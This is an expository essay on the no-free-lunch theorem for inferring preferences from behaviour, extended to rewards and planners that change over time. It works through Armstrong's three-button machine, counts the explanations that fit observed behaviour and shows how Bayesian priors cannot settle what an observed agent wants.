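# The no-free-lunch theorem for value learning when rewards change over time

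## What the original theorem says

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, which represents what it wants, from its behaviour. The reward function gives a number for every situation and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Economists study the inverse problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both fields, describes a model that inferred from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

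Both fields assume that the people they observe are rational, meaning that they choose whatever maximises expected reward given their beliefs. People often depart from this systematically. They forget, plan too few steps ahead, and base what they will pay partly on irrelevant numbers. An observer who drops the assumption must infer both what a person wants and how that person's wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to infer both. Their result is a "no free lunch" theorem, which is what results are usually called when they show that no method of inference or search succeeds without assumptions about the problem. The proof takes one line, and most of the difficulty is in seeing how much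 the definitions allow.

### The three-button machine

Stuart Armstrong introduced the problem in a blog post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, with a very simple machine. The machine can press button 0 or button 1, and an outsider can press a third button, X. The machine's entire program is to start by pressing 0, switch between 0 and 1 each time the outsider presses X, and shut off after a large number of turns.

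The right way to help the machine depends on what it wants. It may want to press 0, with X overriding it as coercive brain surgery might override a person, and then a helper should keep the outsider away from X. It may want to press 1, with X freeing it from something like an annoying social obligation, and then a helper should press X once and guard it afterward. Or X may change what the machine wants, so that it always does what it wants and a helper has nothing to do.

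Some readers thought the question empty. One commenter compared the machine to a pen whose tip retracts at the press of a button, and asked why we shouldn't just say that such things have no values. Armstrong replied that many human values, the ones people have not examined much, behave like the machine, swayed by considerations whose relevance nobody is sure of. A commenter on Armstrong's later repost asked why these three rewards should count as the natural ones, when a reward for the total number of presses would do as well. That is a good question, and the theorem makes it harder to answer. Like the machine example, every claim that someone's preferences have changed involves one behaviour before an event, another after it, and a dispute about what the event did.

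### Policies, rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann place the agent in a Markov decision process without a reward, which consists of a set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, and a rule giving the probability of each next state when the agent takes a given action in a given state. A *policy* π gives the agent's action in every state. A *reward function* R gives a number between −1 and 1 for each state and action. Policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state, but this is only a small restriction, because a state can contain the whole history so far.

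Armstrong describes his machine only in words, but it fits this format. The state is "even" or "odd", depending on how many times the outsider has pressed X, and we assume that the machine's own presses don't influence the outsider. The policy is to press button 0 in even and button 1 in odd. The three readings become three reward functions. R₀ gives a reward of 1 for pressing button 0 in either state, R₁ gives 1 for pressing button 1 in either state, and R₂ gives 1 for pressing button 0 in even or button 1 in odd. All other rewards are zero.

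A reward function alone predicts nothing. Something has to turn it into action, and Armstrong and Mindermann call that something a *planner*: a function p that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner holds all of the agent's rationality, error and bias. A perfectly rational agent has one planner, a procrastinator has another, and so does an agent that reliably does the opposite of what would serve it. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the policy π when

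p(R) = π,

and such a pair is a *decomposition* of the policy.

All three readings of the machine are compatible with its behavior when paired with a suitable planner. R₀ can be paired with a planner that picks the better-rewarded button in the even state and presses 1 in the odd state whatever the reward. Given R₀, this planner presses 0 and then 1, as observed. R₁ can be paired with a planner that presses 0 in the even state whatever the reward and picks the better-rewarded button in the odd state. R₂ can be paired with a planner that always picks the better-rewarded button. Compatibility rules out pairing that last planner with R₀, because it would then press 0 in both states, which this machine does not do. But R₀ and the planner each still belong to other compatible pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann use nearly the same construction in an appendix on manipulation, where a switch in the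 state marks whether an outside agent has overridden a human's policy.

### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of the paper has two parts. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. For every planner p and every policy π that p can output, there is a reward function R with p(R) = π.

To prove the first half, define the *indifferent planner* p_π as the function that returns π for every reward, so p_π(R) = π for the R in question. The second half is true by definition, since a planner can output a policy only if some reward leads to it.

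Observing an agent's behavior does not restrict what its reward could be, so an observer can learn nothing about what the agent wants from observation alone. Observation does weakly restrict the planner. For example, if a machine sometimes presses 1, its planner cannot be one that presses 0 no matter what.

The theorem still holds if we ban the indifferent planner. Fix any reward R, and define a planner that returns π when given R and, when given any other reward, chooses the better-rewarded action in each state. This planner responds to rewards and is still compatible with π and R. The theorem relies on counting *every* function from rewards to policies as a planner, so excluding one or a few leaves many others. Only a substantive restriction on planners could change the result, and the observer has to supply it.

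Armstrong and Mindermann call their own proof trivial. One NIPS reviewer (2018) argued that the theorem adds little to an earlier one by Everitt and colleagues about agents that observe a corrupted reward signal, because the unknown planner plays the same role as the unknown corruption. The reviewer thought the important contribution was the further result that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem.

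### Three degenerate decompositions

That further result depends on three pairs, called degenerate because each copies the whole policy into the planner or into the reward, and so carries no information about what the agent wants. Building them requires the *greedy planner* p_g, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, and the *policy-copying reward* R_π, which gives 1 for the action the agent takes in a state and 0 for every other action. For any planner p, its negative −p flips the sign of the reward before planning, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). The negative of the greedy planner therefore picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

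The pairs are the indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere, (p_π, 0); the greedy planner with the policy-copying reward, (p_g, R_π); and the second pair with both signs reversed, (−p_g, −R_π). The rewards for the three-button machine follow, with the entry for button 0 before that for button 1.

| State | Observed action | Zero reward | R_π | −R_π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | press 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | −1, 0 |
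| odd | press 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, −1 |

The indifferent planner ignores the zeros and returns the observed policy by definition. The greedy planner picks the button with the larger entry under R_π, which is button 0 in even and button 1 in odd. The anti-greedy planner picks the button with the smaller entry under −R_π, which is −1 for those same buttons. All three pairs give the observed policy, and the same check works for any number of states and actions.

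The R_π column is the same as R₂, the reward under which X changes what the machine wants. So in this small example, the reading that seemed to describe a change in preference is the same as the pair that copies the behaviour into the reward. Nothing in the table distinguishes a real change in preference from a reward that merely copies the behaviour.

The reversal of signs works far beyond the greedy planner. If (p, R) is any compatible pair, then

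(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π,

so (−p, −R) is compatible as well. The reversed reward is always a legitimate candidate, because rewards range over an interval symmetric around zero. Take the reading on which the machine wants to press 0 and X overrides it. Its reversal is a machine that dislikes pressing 0, chooses the worse button as long as the count is even, and loses control of its choice when the count is odd. The two accounts predict the same presses for ever.

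One commenter on Armstrong's repost found this absurd. He had used a knife that morning to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and he thought this ruled out any theory that he wanted to stab himself. But the reversed pair, in which he wanted to stab himself and systematically acts against his own wishes, also predicts the sandwich. Ruling it out requires an assumption about his planner, though nearly everyone would grant it. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward is easy and takes at most one bit of information, but that an enormous number of rewards remain, and narrowing them down to the right one takes much more information.

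### An older ambiguity, which more watching can reduce

Inverse reinforcement learning had an ambiguity problem long before this theorem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gave the standard account of it for agents known to be optimal. Part of the ambiguity is in the choice of units, since adding a constant to every reward or multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes no decision. A reward that is constant everywhere makes every policy optimal, so no observation can exclude it. The rest of the ambiguity comes from observing the agent in too few environments. For example, if an agent always walks to square x in a maze, it may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little. One maze may not be enough to distinguish these possibilities, but a second maze with the walls moved can be.

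Amin and Singh showed that an observer who can design the environments can recover the whole reward function, apart from its units, provided it is not constant. The observer first gives the agent choices between staying in one state and moving to another, and uses the agent's preferences to find the best and worst states. For each remaining state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, adjusting the odds by repeated halving until the two options are nearly equal in value. With d states and a tolerance of ε, on the order of log(d/ε) environments are enough.

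Every step of this procedure assumes that the agent chooses what it prefers. If the agent always picks what is worst for it, the procedure returns its rewards in reverse order. With rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a state worth r is assigned 1 − r, and no contradiction arises that would reveal the error. Observing the agent in more environments does not help in general either. Armstrong and Mindermann only assert this, but the argument is short. If the state includes the name of the environment, the agent's behaviour in all environments forms a single policy on a larger set of states. Theorem 1 applies to that policy as to any other, including for rewards that are the same in every environment.

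The degenerate rewards already arise in the older problem, where the agent is optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions both a constant reward and a reward given only for the observed action as pathological solutions of that problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's addition was to treat the planner as unknown.

### A policy known in full

To rule out scarce data as the source of the trouble, the paper makes the generous assumption that the observer already knows the policy and the environment perfectly. A policy covers every state, including those the agent never reaches, so the observer of the three-button machine knows what it would do after a press of X even if nobody ever presses X. Watching longer would not reveal anything this observer still doesn't know.

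In terms of probability, every compatible pair predicts the known policy with certainty. Bayes's rule then leaves the odds between any two of them where they stood before the first observation:

P(p, R | π) / P(p′, R′ | π) = P(p, R) / P(p′, R′).

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this to a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The two theories make the same predictions, so no experiment can tell them apart, and a physicist loses nothing by using either. With preferences the choice matters, because two explanations of a person's behaviour can agree on everything the person will ever do and still imply opposite instructions for a machine built to serve that person.

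The policy leaves out what happens inside the agent. The paper's example is Alice, who calls in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging his chances from his confident manner. Her call is consistent with both explanations. Inspecting her algorithm might show which is correct, but only to someone already sure that the part labelled as an estimate of the cards really is one, and the algorithm does not supply that judgement about meaning.

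Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Hume argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises about what is, unless some further premise connects them. Here the behaviour is the "is", the reward function is the "ought", and the missing premise is an account of the planner. They also put the point as a formula. The probability of the behaviour given a reward is

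P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p),

a sum over all planners, and it has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner. The comparison is apt as to structure, though a little loose. Hume was writing about morals, and whether Alice wants money looks like an ordinary fact about Alice. What carries over is the need for a premise from elsewhere, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*.

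Later work has mostly treated the theorem as a constraint on method. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) conclude from it that anyone inferring rewards must either assume a model of how rewards produce behaviour or learn one from examples. They take the second approach, training a system on behaviour whose true rewards are known so that it can map new behaviour to rewards without an explicit planner. Their guarantee holds for any behaviour, however irrational, as long as the relation between reward and behaviour is the same in use as in training. That condition fails if the agent's way of planning changes between training and use.

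## The theorem when rewards and planners can change

Theorem 1 is about an agent with one policy, one reward function and one planner. A claim that someone's preferences have changed involves at least two policies, and the difference between them may be due to a change in the reward, the planner or both. Armstrong and Mindermann did not state their theorem for this case. The four-part extension below is not a published result, but each part follows from their definitions in a line or two.

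Let time run in steps t = 1, 2, …, T. At step t the agent has a policy π_t, a reward function R_t and a planner p_t, over the same states and actions throughout. The sequence of policies is the *policy history* and the sequence of rewards is the *reward history*. A *drifting planner* is one that may differ from step to step. An explanation is compatible with the policy history when

p_t(R_t) = π_t at every step t.

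How much this rules out depends on what the observer allows to change.

1. If both the planner and the reward may change, every reward history fits every policy history.
2. If only the planner may change, every constant reward fits every policy history.
3. If only the reward may change, a reward history fits under some fixed planner exactly when equal rewards always go with equal policies. That is, whenever R_t = R_u, also π_t = π_u.
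4. If neither may change, only a constant policy has an explanation, and then every reward fits it.

For the first case, let p_t be the indifferent planner for π_t, so that p_t(R_t) = π_t for any R_t. This holds even when all the rewards are equal, so it proves the second case too.

For the third, suppose that a fixed planner p fits and that R_t = R_u. Then π_t = p(R_t) = p(R_u) = π_u. Conversely, suppose that equal rewards always go with equal policies. Define p(R_t) = π_t for the rewards in the history, and let p choose the better-rewarded action in each state for every other reward. This assigns exactly one policy to each reward, so p is a planner, and it fits at every step.

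In the fourth case, p(R) is a single policy, so every π_t must equal it. If the policy is constant, Theorem 1 gives a planner for any reward.

The third case is the only one in which a change in policy gives any information about a change in reward. The planner is fixed, so if the policy changes, the reward must have changed too. But this does not show what the reward was before or after, since any two different reward functions are compatible with the change in policy. The reward can also change while the policy stays the same.

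### The three-button machine in the four cases

In the earlier treatment of Armstrong's machine, the state included the number of times X had been pressed. To ask whether X changes the machine, we remove that count, leaving a single state. The outsider presses X after step 1 and again after step 2, so the machine presses 0, then 1, then 0. Each pair below gives the reward for button 0, then for button 1.

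| What may change | Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Planners at steps 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (0, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0) | anti-greedy, greedy, greedy |
| Planner only | (1, 0) throughout | greedy, anti-greedy, greedy |
| Planner only | (0, 1) throughout | anti-greedy, greedy, anti-greedy |
| Reward only | (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) | greedy throughout |
| Reward only | (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) | anti-greedy throughout |
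| Neither | none | none |

In the first row, the machine's reward favors button 1 until the reward changes at step 3. The machine chooses badly at step 1 by pressing button 0, then chooses well at step 2 by pressing button 1. No fixed planner allows this history, because a fixed planner would press the same button at both steps if the reward were the same. X overrides the machine in the second row's reading and frees it in the third's.

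The two "reward only" rows both show a reversal of preference, but case 3 guarantees only that the reward changes, and the change may be just a slight weakening of the same preference. For example, the rewards (1, 0), (0.9, 0), (1, 0) favour button 0 throughout, yet they fit a fixed planner that presses 1 when given exactly (0.9, 0) and otherwise picks the better-rewarded button. This planner is absurd, but the definition allows it. The machine's return to button 0 at step 3 also doesn't prove that its old reward came back, because the third reward only has to differ from the second.

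The last row is empty only because the state leaves out the count of presses. If the state includes it, the machine follows one constant rule. Whether the machine changed therefore depends partly on what the observer includes in the state. In their appendix on manipulation, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two planners, one fully rational and one overridden while a switch is on, and two rewards, one unaffected by the switch and one "twisted" to match the new behaviour. Three of the four combinations are compatible with the observed behaviour. The exception is the rational planner with the unaffected reward, which predicts the same behaviour whether the switch is on or off.

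### Learning or a change of taste

Researchers who study changing behaviour usually choose a case before they look at the data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes a film viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. It assumes case 2, in which the viewer's reward is fixed and the viewer gradually discovers it. Under case 3, the same viewing record would belong to someone whose taste moved towards thrillers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) also looks for a single fixed reward, one that explains every update in a sequence of policies.

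Case 2 alone would allow the observer to infer any reward, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to restrict how the planner drifts. They assume, among other things, that the learner's average regret per step, the value it loses by not always taking the best action, approaches zero over time. In the simplest setting, with a single state, the observer can then predict at each step a reward concentrated on the learner's last action. Acting on these predictions gives a total regret at most one unit higher than the learner's own. The predicted reward is the policy-copying reward delayed by one step, and it works here because the assumption guarantees that the learner ends up choosing well. Even so, the observer learns only which action is best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any method of estimating the full reward has a total error that grows in proportion to time for some learner of this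 kind.

### The date as part of the state

Case 1 has a second proof, which uses the 2018 theorem without altering it. Replace each state s by the pair (t, s), so that the state includes the date. *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator* (2025) describes this as a way to turn any decision process whose rules vary over time into one whose rules do not. Now define

π\*(t, s) = π_t(s) and R\*((t, s), a) = R_t(s, a).

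The whole policy history is now a single policy and the whole reward history a single reward function, so Theorem 1 applies. This step is allowed because, according to a footnote in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, the state can contain the whole history, and the length of a history gives the date. Their proof uses the indifferent planner for π\*, which splits into one indifferent planner per date, the same construction as in the first proof.

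This second route also exposes a weakness in case 3. Take any drifting planner p_1, …, p_T and combine its parts into a single planner P, which checks the date and does what that date's planner would have done:

P(R\*)(t, s) = p_t(R_t)(s).

P never changes, yet it produces everything the drifting planner produced. A fixed planner that can use the date is equivalent to a drifting planner, so case 3 excludes nothing unless the planner is barred from using the date and anything that stands in for it, such as the agent's age or a running count of presses of X. The argument "she decides things the way she always did, so her wants must have changed" therefore relies on an assumption about what her way of deciding can depend on.

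Researchers often add more information to the state. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) include several previous states in the current one, so that a mouse's inferred reward can depend on where it has just been. This can improve predictions, but it doesn't settle whose wants count. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose reward function depends on their cognitive state, meaning their beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate outcomes. They point out that moving the cognitive state into the environment's state would leave open which of the person's reward functions an AI system should serve.

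### Planners that look ahead

So far each planner has seen only the current step's reward, but someone saving for a house acts on what they expect to want later. A planner that looks ahead takes the rest of the reward history and returns a policy for now:

π_t = f(R_t, R_{t+1}, …, R_T).

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study agents of this kind, which are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. The agent values its actions by working backwards from the last step, where an action is worth its immediate reward. At each earlier step, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows. A reward at step 40 can therefore affect what the agent does at step 10.

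Cases 1 and 2 still hold, because indifferent planners ignore future rewards as well as present ones. In case 3, by the same argument as before, a fixed f now exists exactly when equal *remaining* reward histories go with equal policies. If time stops at step T, the remaining histories at two different steps have different lengths and are never equal. Their length identifies the current step, so a fixed f can return a different policy at each step. It can therefore fit any reward history to any policy history, even when the reward is constant, so case 4 no longer imposes a constraint either. For example, a gardener may plant oaks at forty and only annuals at ninety without any change in taste.

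If time never stops, case 3 partly holds again. A change of policy between two steps then shows that the reward changes at some point after the earlier step, though perhaps much later. For example, a tenant may stop buying furniture in May because she knows that she will want to live abroad in September.

### What an observer sees of a changing policy

Everything above assumes that the observer knows every policy in full. That is a reasonable idealisation for a fixed policy. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* that an observer can learn a fixed policy by collecting enough examples of what the agent does. If the policy changes at every step, the observer can't do this, because it sees each policy take only one action in one state.

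Suppose there are five states and two actions. A policy is then five binary choices, or five bits. Each step reveals one bit, which leaves 16 of the 32 possible policies for that step. If the policy can change at every step, the observer has seen only 10 of 50 bits after ten steps. The other four bits at each step describe what the agent would have done in the other states at that time, and the observer cannot learn them from later observations of the same agent. If the policy were fixed, five observations, one in each state, would reveal it completely.

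It also becomes hard to tell whether anything changed. A record of single actions fits a constant policy unless the agent returns to some state and acts differently there. If the agent passes through five different states in five steps, the record fits a constant policy whatever actions it takes, and so, by case 4, a fixed planner with any fixed reward. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019) make a related point about agents that plan in changing environments in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*. They write that adding time to the state is trivial if the agent can repeat the process, but not if the experience is unique, because the agent cannot explore along the time axis. Someone observing a single life cannot explore along the time axis either.

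### Borrowing observations

An observer can try to fill the gaps with observations from other episodes, neighbouring policies or other individuals. Using repeated episodes assumes that the agent's wants and way of planning follow the same schedule every time. Shehab and colleagues could guarantee this because they simulated their agent, which moved around a 25-cell grid for 50 steps while its reward changed five times. Their method counts observations separately for each of the 1,250 combinations of cell and time step. With 8 million runs, it found all five changes in each of ten trials. It found an average of 3.5 changes with 1 million runs and 1.1 with 200,000. It never found more changes than there were, so when data is scarce, this method can make the reward look more stable than it is.

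Using data from neighbouring policies to estimate a policy assumes that policies change slowly. Sivakumar and colleagues group consecutive episodes of a learning agent into bundles and estimate one policy for each bundle. They assume that successive policies differ by at most a small amount ε in any state, measured by how far the action probabilities move. Larger bundles reduce the sampling error but add an error from drift, which grows with ε and the size of the bundle. For the deterministic policies of the 2018 theorem, switching from one action to another is a change of 1, the largest possible, so for any ε below 1 the assumption means that the policy never changes.

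Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, pooled data across both outings and animals. They studied two groups of ten mice in a labyrinth for seven hours and restarted the clock each time a mouse left home. They inferred that thirsty mice valued water most at first and home most after about six seconds. The method needs more than a hundred similar trajectories, so they used a clustering algorithm to select about 200 with a similar course over time. Ke and colleagues regard this need for similar trajectories as a serious limitation. The selection also dropped roughly the first 25 outings of each animal, which suited Ashwood and colleagues because they did not want to model learning. It had therefore already removed much of the behaviour that case 2 would explain.

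With people, pooling requires everyone to have the same policy on the same date. Psychologists call a weaker version of this assumption ergodicity. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* defines a process as ergodic when patterns across individuals match patterns within one individual over time. The assumption often fails. For example, faster people tend to be more accurate, but a person who tries to go faster becomes less accurate. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports that Fisher and colleagues, using six samples, found variance up to four times larger within individuals than in groups. Across people, more fear always went with more avoidance, but within individuals the link varied widely, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid. An observer who fills in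 one person's four missing bits from four other people may therefore infer a policy that none of the five follows.

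## How fast the number of explanations grows

Even if an observer has enough data to know every policy in full, many explanations still fit, and their number grows with each step. Armstrong and Mindermann let rewards take any value between −1 and 1, which allows infinitely many reward functions, so counting explanations requires a finite list. Here, the agent has one of r possible reward functions and one of m possible policies at each of T steps. The counts below follow from the definitions by multiplying the number of options for each choice, and are not published results.

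A planner assigns one of the m policies to each of the r rewards, so there are m^r planners. To build a pair that fits one observed policy, choose any of the r rewards. The planner must return the observed policy for that reward, and it can return anything for the other r − 1. One step therefore has

r · m^(r−1)

compatible pairs. If both the planner and the reward may change, every step is a separate choice, and T steps have (r · m^(r−1))^T explanations. If only the planner may change, the reward is a single choice and the planner is T choices, which gives r · m^((r−1)T).

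If only the reward may change, the number of explanations depends on what the agent did. For each planner, the number of possible reward sequences is the product, over all steps, of the number of rewards that the planner maps to the policy observed at that step. The total number of explanations is the sum of these products over all planners.

### Ten steps of the three-button machine

The single-state version of Armstrong's machine has two policies, pressing 0 and pressing 1. If we allow two rewards, (1, 0) and (0, 1), there are four planners: greedy, anti-greedy, always-0 and always-1. When the machine presses 0, four planner-reward pairs fit its behavior: the greedy planner with (1, 0), the anti-greedy planner with (0, 1), and the always-0 planner with either reward.

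The table covers ten steps. An explanation is a reward history together with the planner at each step, and several explanations can share one reward history.

| What may change | Explanations if the policy changes once | Reward histories among them | Explanations if the policy never changes | Reward histories among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Reward only | 2 | 2 | 1,026 | 1,024 |
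| Planner only | 2,048 | 2 | 2,048 | 2 |
| Both | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

The last row is the same whether or not the policy changes, because each step contributes four pairs whatever the machine presses.

If the planner is fixed, a single change of policy reduces the number of explanations from 1,026 to two. If the machine presses 0 throughout, the always-0 planner fits all 1,024 reward histories, and the greedy and anti-greedy planners fit one constant history each. If the machine ever switches, neither the always-0 nor the always-1 planner fits its behavior. The only explanations left are the greedy planner with one reward history and the anti-greedy planner with the opposite history.

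The larger numbers exaggerate the observer's uncertainty about the machine's rewards. When only the planner may change, the 2,048 explanations contain two reward histories, because most of them differ only in what the planner would have done with a reward that the machine didn't have. When both may change, the million or so explanations contain only 1,024 reward histories, but these include every possible one.

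### More rewards than policies

A fixed planner leaves only two explanations after a change because this machine has only as many rewards as policies. With two more rewards, (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), r = 4 and one fixed planner can map two of the rewards to pressing 0 and the other two to pressing 1. Under that planner alone, two rewards fit the observed action at every step, so at least 2^T reward histories remain after T steps, or 1,024 after ten.

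If the machine presses 0 five times and then 1 five times, 7,332 reward histories fit its behavior under at least one fixed planner. That is about 0.7% of the 1,048,576 histories that four rewards allow. Fixing the planner therefore rules out most histories, but the number that remain still grows exponentially with the number of presses. Realistic cases are like this one, because a reward function gives a number to every action in every state, while a policy only picks one action in each.

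### Planners that read the whole reward history

The count grows much faster if the planner at each step can take the whole reward history into account. There are r^T reward histories for it to read and m^T policy histories that it can produce over T steps. The argument for a single step applies again, with r^T in place of r and m^T in place of m, so the number of explanations is

r^T · m^(T(r^T − 1)).

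The number of explanations grows doubly exponentially, meaning that T appears in the exponent of an exponent. For the two-reward machine, the formula gives 4 explanations for one step, 256 for two and 16,777,216 for three. For ten steps, the number has 3,083 digits. If the planner at each step uses only present and future rewards, like the planner of someone saving for a house, the number for ten steps still has 616 digits. The doubly exponential growth comes from the number of possible planners, as there are only 1,024 reward histories for ten steps.

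### Three bits of unknowns for each bit of evidence

We can also see the growth by comparing the unknowns and the evidence that each step adds. In the two-reward machine, the reward at a step is one bit and the planner, one of four, is two bits. If both may change at every step, each step adds three bits of unknowns, but the button press provides only one bit of evidence, so two more bits remain unknown. After ten steps, 20 bits remain unknown, which gives the 2^20 = 1,048,576 explanations in the table.

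If the planner is fixed, its two bits count only once, so there are 12 bits of unknowns over ten steps. If the policy changes during those steps, observing its history removes 11 of them. The remaining bit is the direction in which the reward changed.

In general, each step of the drifting case adds log₂ r + r log₂ m bits of unknowns and log₂ m bits of evidence. The earlier example with five states and two actions has m = 32 possible policies. If the reward for each state and action is −1, 0 or 1, it also has r = 59,049 possible reward functions. Each step then adds about 295,261 bits of unknowns and five bits of evidence.

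### When the evidence changes nothing

To go from counts to probabilities, the observer needs a *prior*, the probability of each explanation before any observation. Bayes's rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the probability of each explanation afterward. With one natural-looking prior, the posterior over reward histories is identical to the prior.

Suppose that the planners at different steps are independent of one another and of the rewards, and that at each step all m^r planners are equally likely. Fix any reward history. At step t, m^(r−1) of the planners turn R_t into the observed policy π_t, so the probability of π_t is 1/m, whatever R_t is. Because the steps are independent,

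P(π₁, …, π_T | R₁, …, R_T) = (1/m)^T.

Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of each reward history by this number, then rescales the results to sum to one. The number is the same for every reward history, so the probabilities don't change. An observer who starts out 95% sure that the machine's reward never changes will still be 95% sure after watching it switch buttons at every step.

Statisticians call a model *nonidentified* when different values of its unknowns predict the same data. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, points out that a Bayesian can always analyse such a model by choosing a proper prior, but that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the prior and the posterior are identical.

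The proof also works under a weaker assumption than a uniform prior over planners, namely that at each step the observed policy is equally likely under every reward. For example, if a fair coin decides at each step whether the machine is greedy or anti-greedy, a press of button 0 is equally likely under (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the observer again learns nothing about the rewards.

### One unknown planner over two steps

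If the planner stays the same, the evidence does change the probabilities. Suppose the two-reward machine draws one of its four planners with equal probability and keeps it for two steps. The reward at each step is independently (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, so the prior probability that both steps have the same reward is 1/2.

If the machine presses 0 twice, six of the sixteen combinations of planner and reward history fit. The always-0 planner fits with all four reward histories, and the greedy and anti-greedy planners fit with one each. The two rewards are equal in four of these six combinations, so the chance that they are equal rises to 2/3. With r equally likely rewards and m policies, this chance is m/(m + r − 1). With two rewards and 32 policies, it is 32/33, because different rewards would seldom lead to the same policy by chance.

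If the machine presses 0 and then 1, the reward must have changed, as with any fixed planner, but both directions of change remain equally likely.

That certainty holds only if the planner stays the same. Suppose that with probability q the machine draws a new planner between the steps. If its policies then differ, the chance that its reward changed is 1/(1 + q). With q = 0.1 this is about 91%, and with q = 1 it is back to 1/2.

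### Does the uniform prior assume its conclusion?

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, criticise older theorems for a similar use of uniform probabilities. They illustrate those theorems with someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible sequences of good and bad breakfasts. Any rule that predicts the next breakfast from the earlier ones makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. If all eight sequences are equally likely, no rule does better on average than guessing.

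Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that giving the sequences equal probabilities already assumes that learning is impossible, since earlier breakfasts then carry no information about later ones. They argue that anyone who makes that assumption has to justify it.

The same objection applies to a uniform prior over planners. Under that prior, an agent is no more likely to pick the better-rewarded button than the worse one, and hardly anyone believes that about people. The proof therefore shows that behaviour cannot correct an observer who starts with this prior, not that behaviour is useless as evidence about what people want.

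Sterkenburg and Grünwald also offer a weaker theorem, which doesn't involve probabilities, that no rule using data alone succeeds in every situation where some other such rule succeeds. The counts imply something similar. When both the planner and the reward may change, any method that turns a policy history into a single guess about the reward history makes the same guess for all r^T reward histories that fit, so it is wrong for all but one. For each of the others, some different method would have guessed right.

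### What a good prior can do

A large number of hypotheses is not fatal in itself. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains how neural networks can make good predictions although they are flexible enough to fit almost any data. He uses a standard bound on the error that a hypothesis h makes on new data. If errors lie between 0 and 1 and the n observations are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ

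new error ≤ observed error + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n].

The bound depends on the hypothesis's prior weight, P(h), rather than on the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 observations and δ = 0.05, a hypothesis with a prior weight of one in 1,048,576 has an error on new data at most 0.092 above its observed error. This holds even if infinitely many other hypotheses share the remaining weight.

Wilson gives the example of fitting curves with polynomials up to the fifteenth power. Such a polynomial can bend to fit random noise if nothing constrains it. With a penalty that rises with the power, it did at least as well as both a quadratic and the unpenalised polynomial on three test problems, whatever the amount of data.

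But the bound applies to predicting more data of the same kind, and compatible explanations all predict the behaviour equally well. A good prior can still favour the right explanation, but the data don't support it over the others.

A prior can greatly improve the observer's guess without reducing the number of explanations that fit, which is 1,024 after ten steps. Suppose that at each step the machine is greedy with probability 0.9 and anti-greedy otherwise, and that both rewards are equally likely. Each press then indicates the right reward with probability 0.9, so after ten steps the observer's best guess at the whole reward history is correct with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the machine were equally likely to be greedy or anti-greedy at each step, that probability would be 1/1,024.

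The observer has to get the figure of 0.9 from somewhere other than the presses. Both rewards are equally likely, so the machine presses each button half the time whether it is usually greedy, usually anti-greedy or neither. An observer who used 0.1 instead would confidently infer the wrong reward.

The count shows how much information the observer's assumptions have to supply. Picking out one reward history from 1,024 takes ten bits, one for each step. The assumptions have to apply to every step, but they need not grow in number as the history gets longer, because a single assumption about how the machine usually plans can supply evidence at every step.

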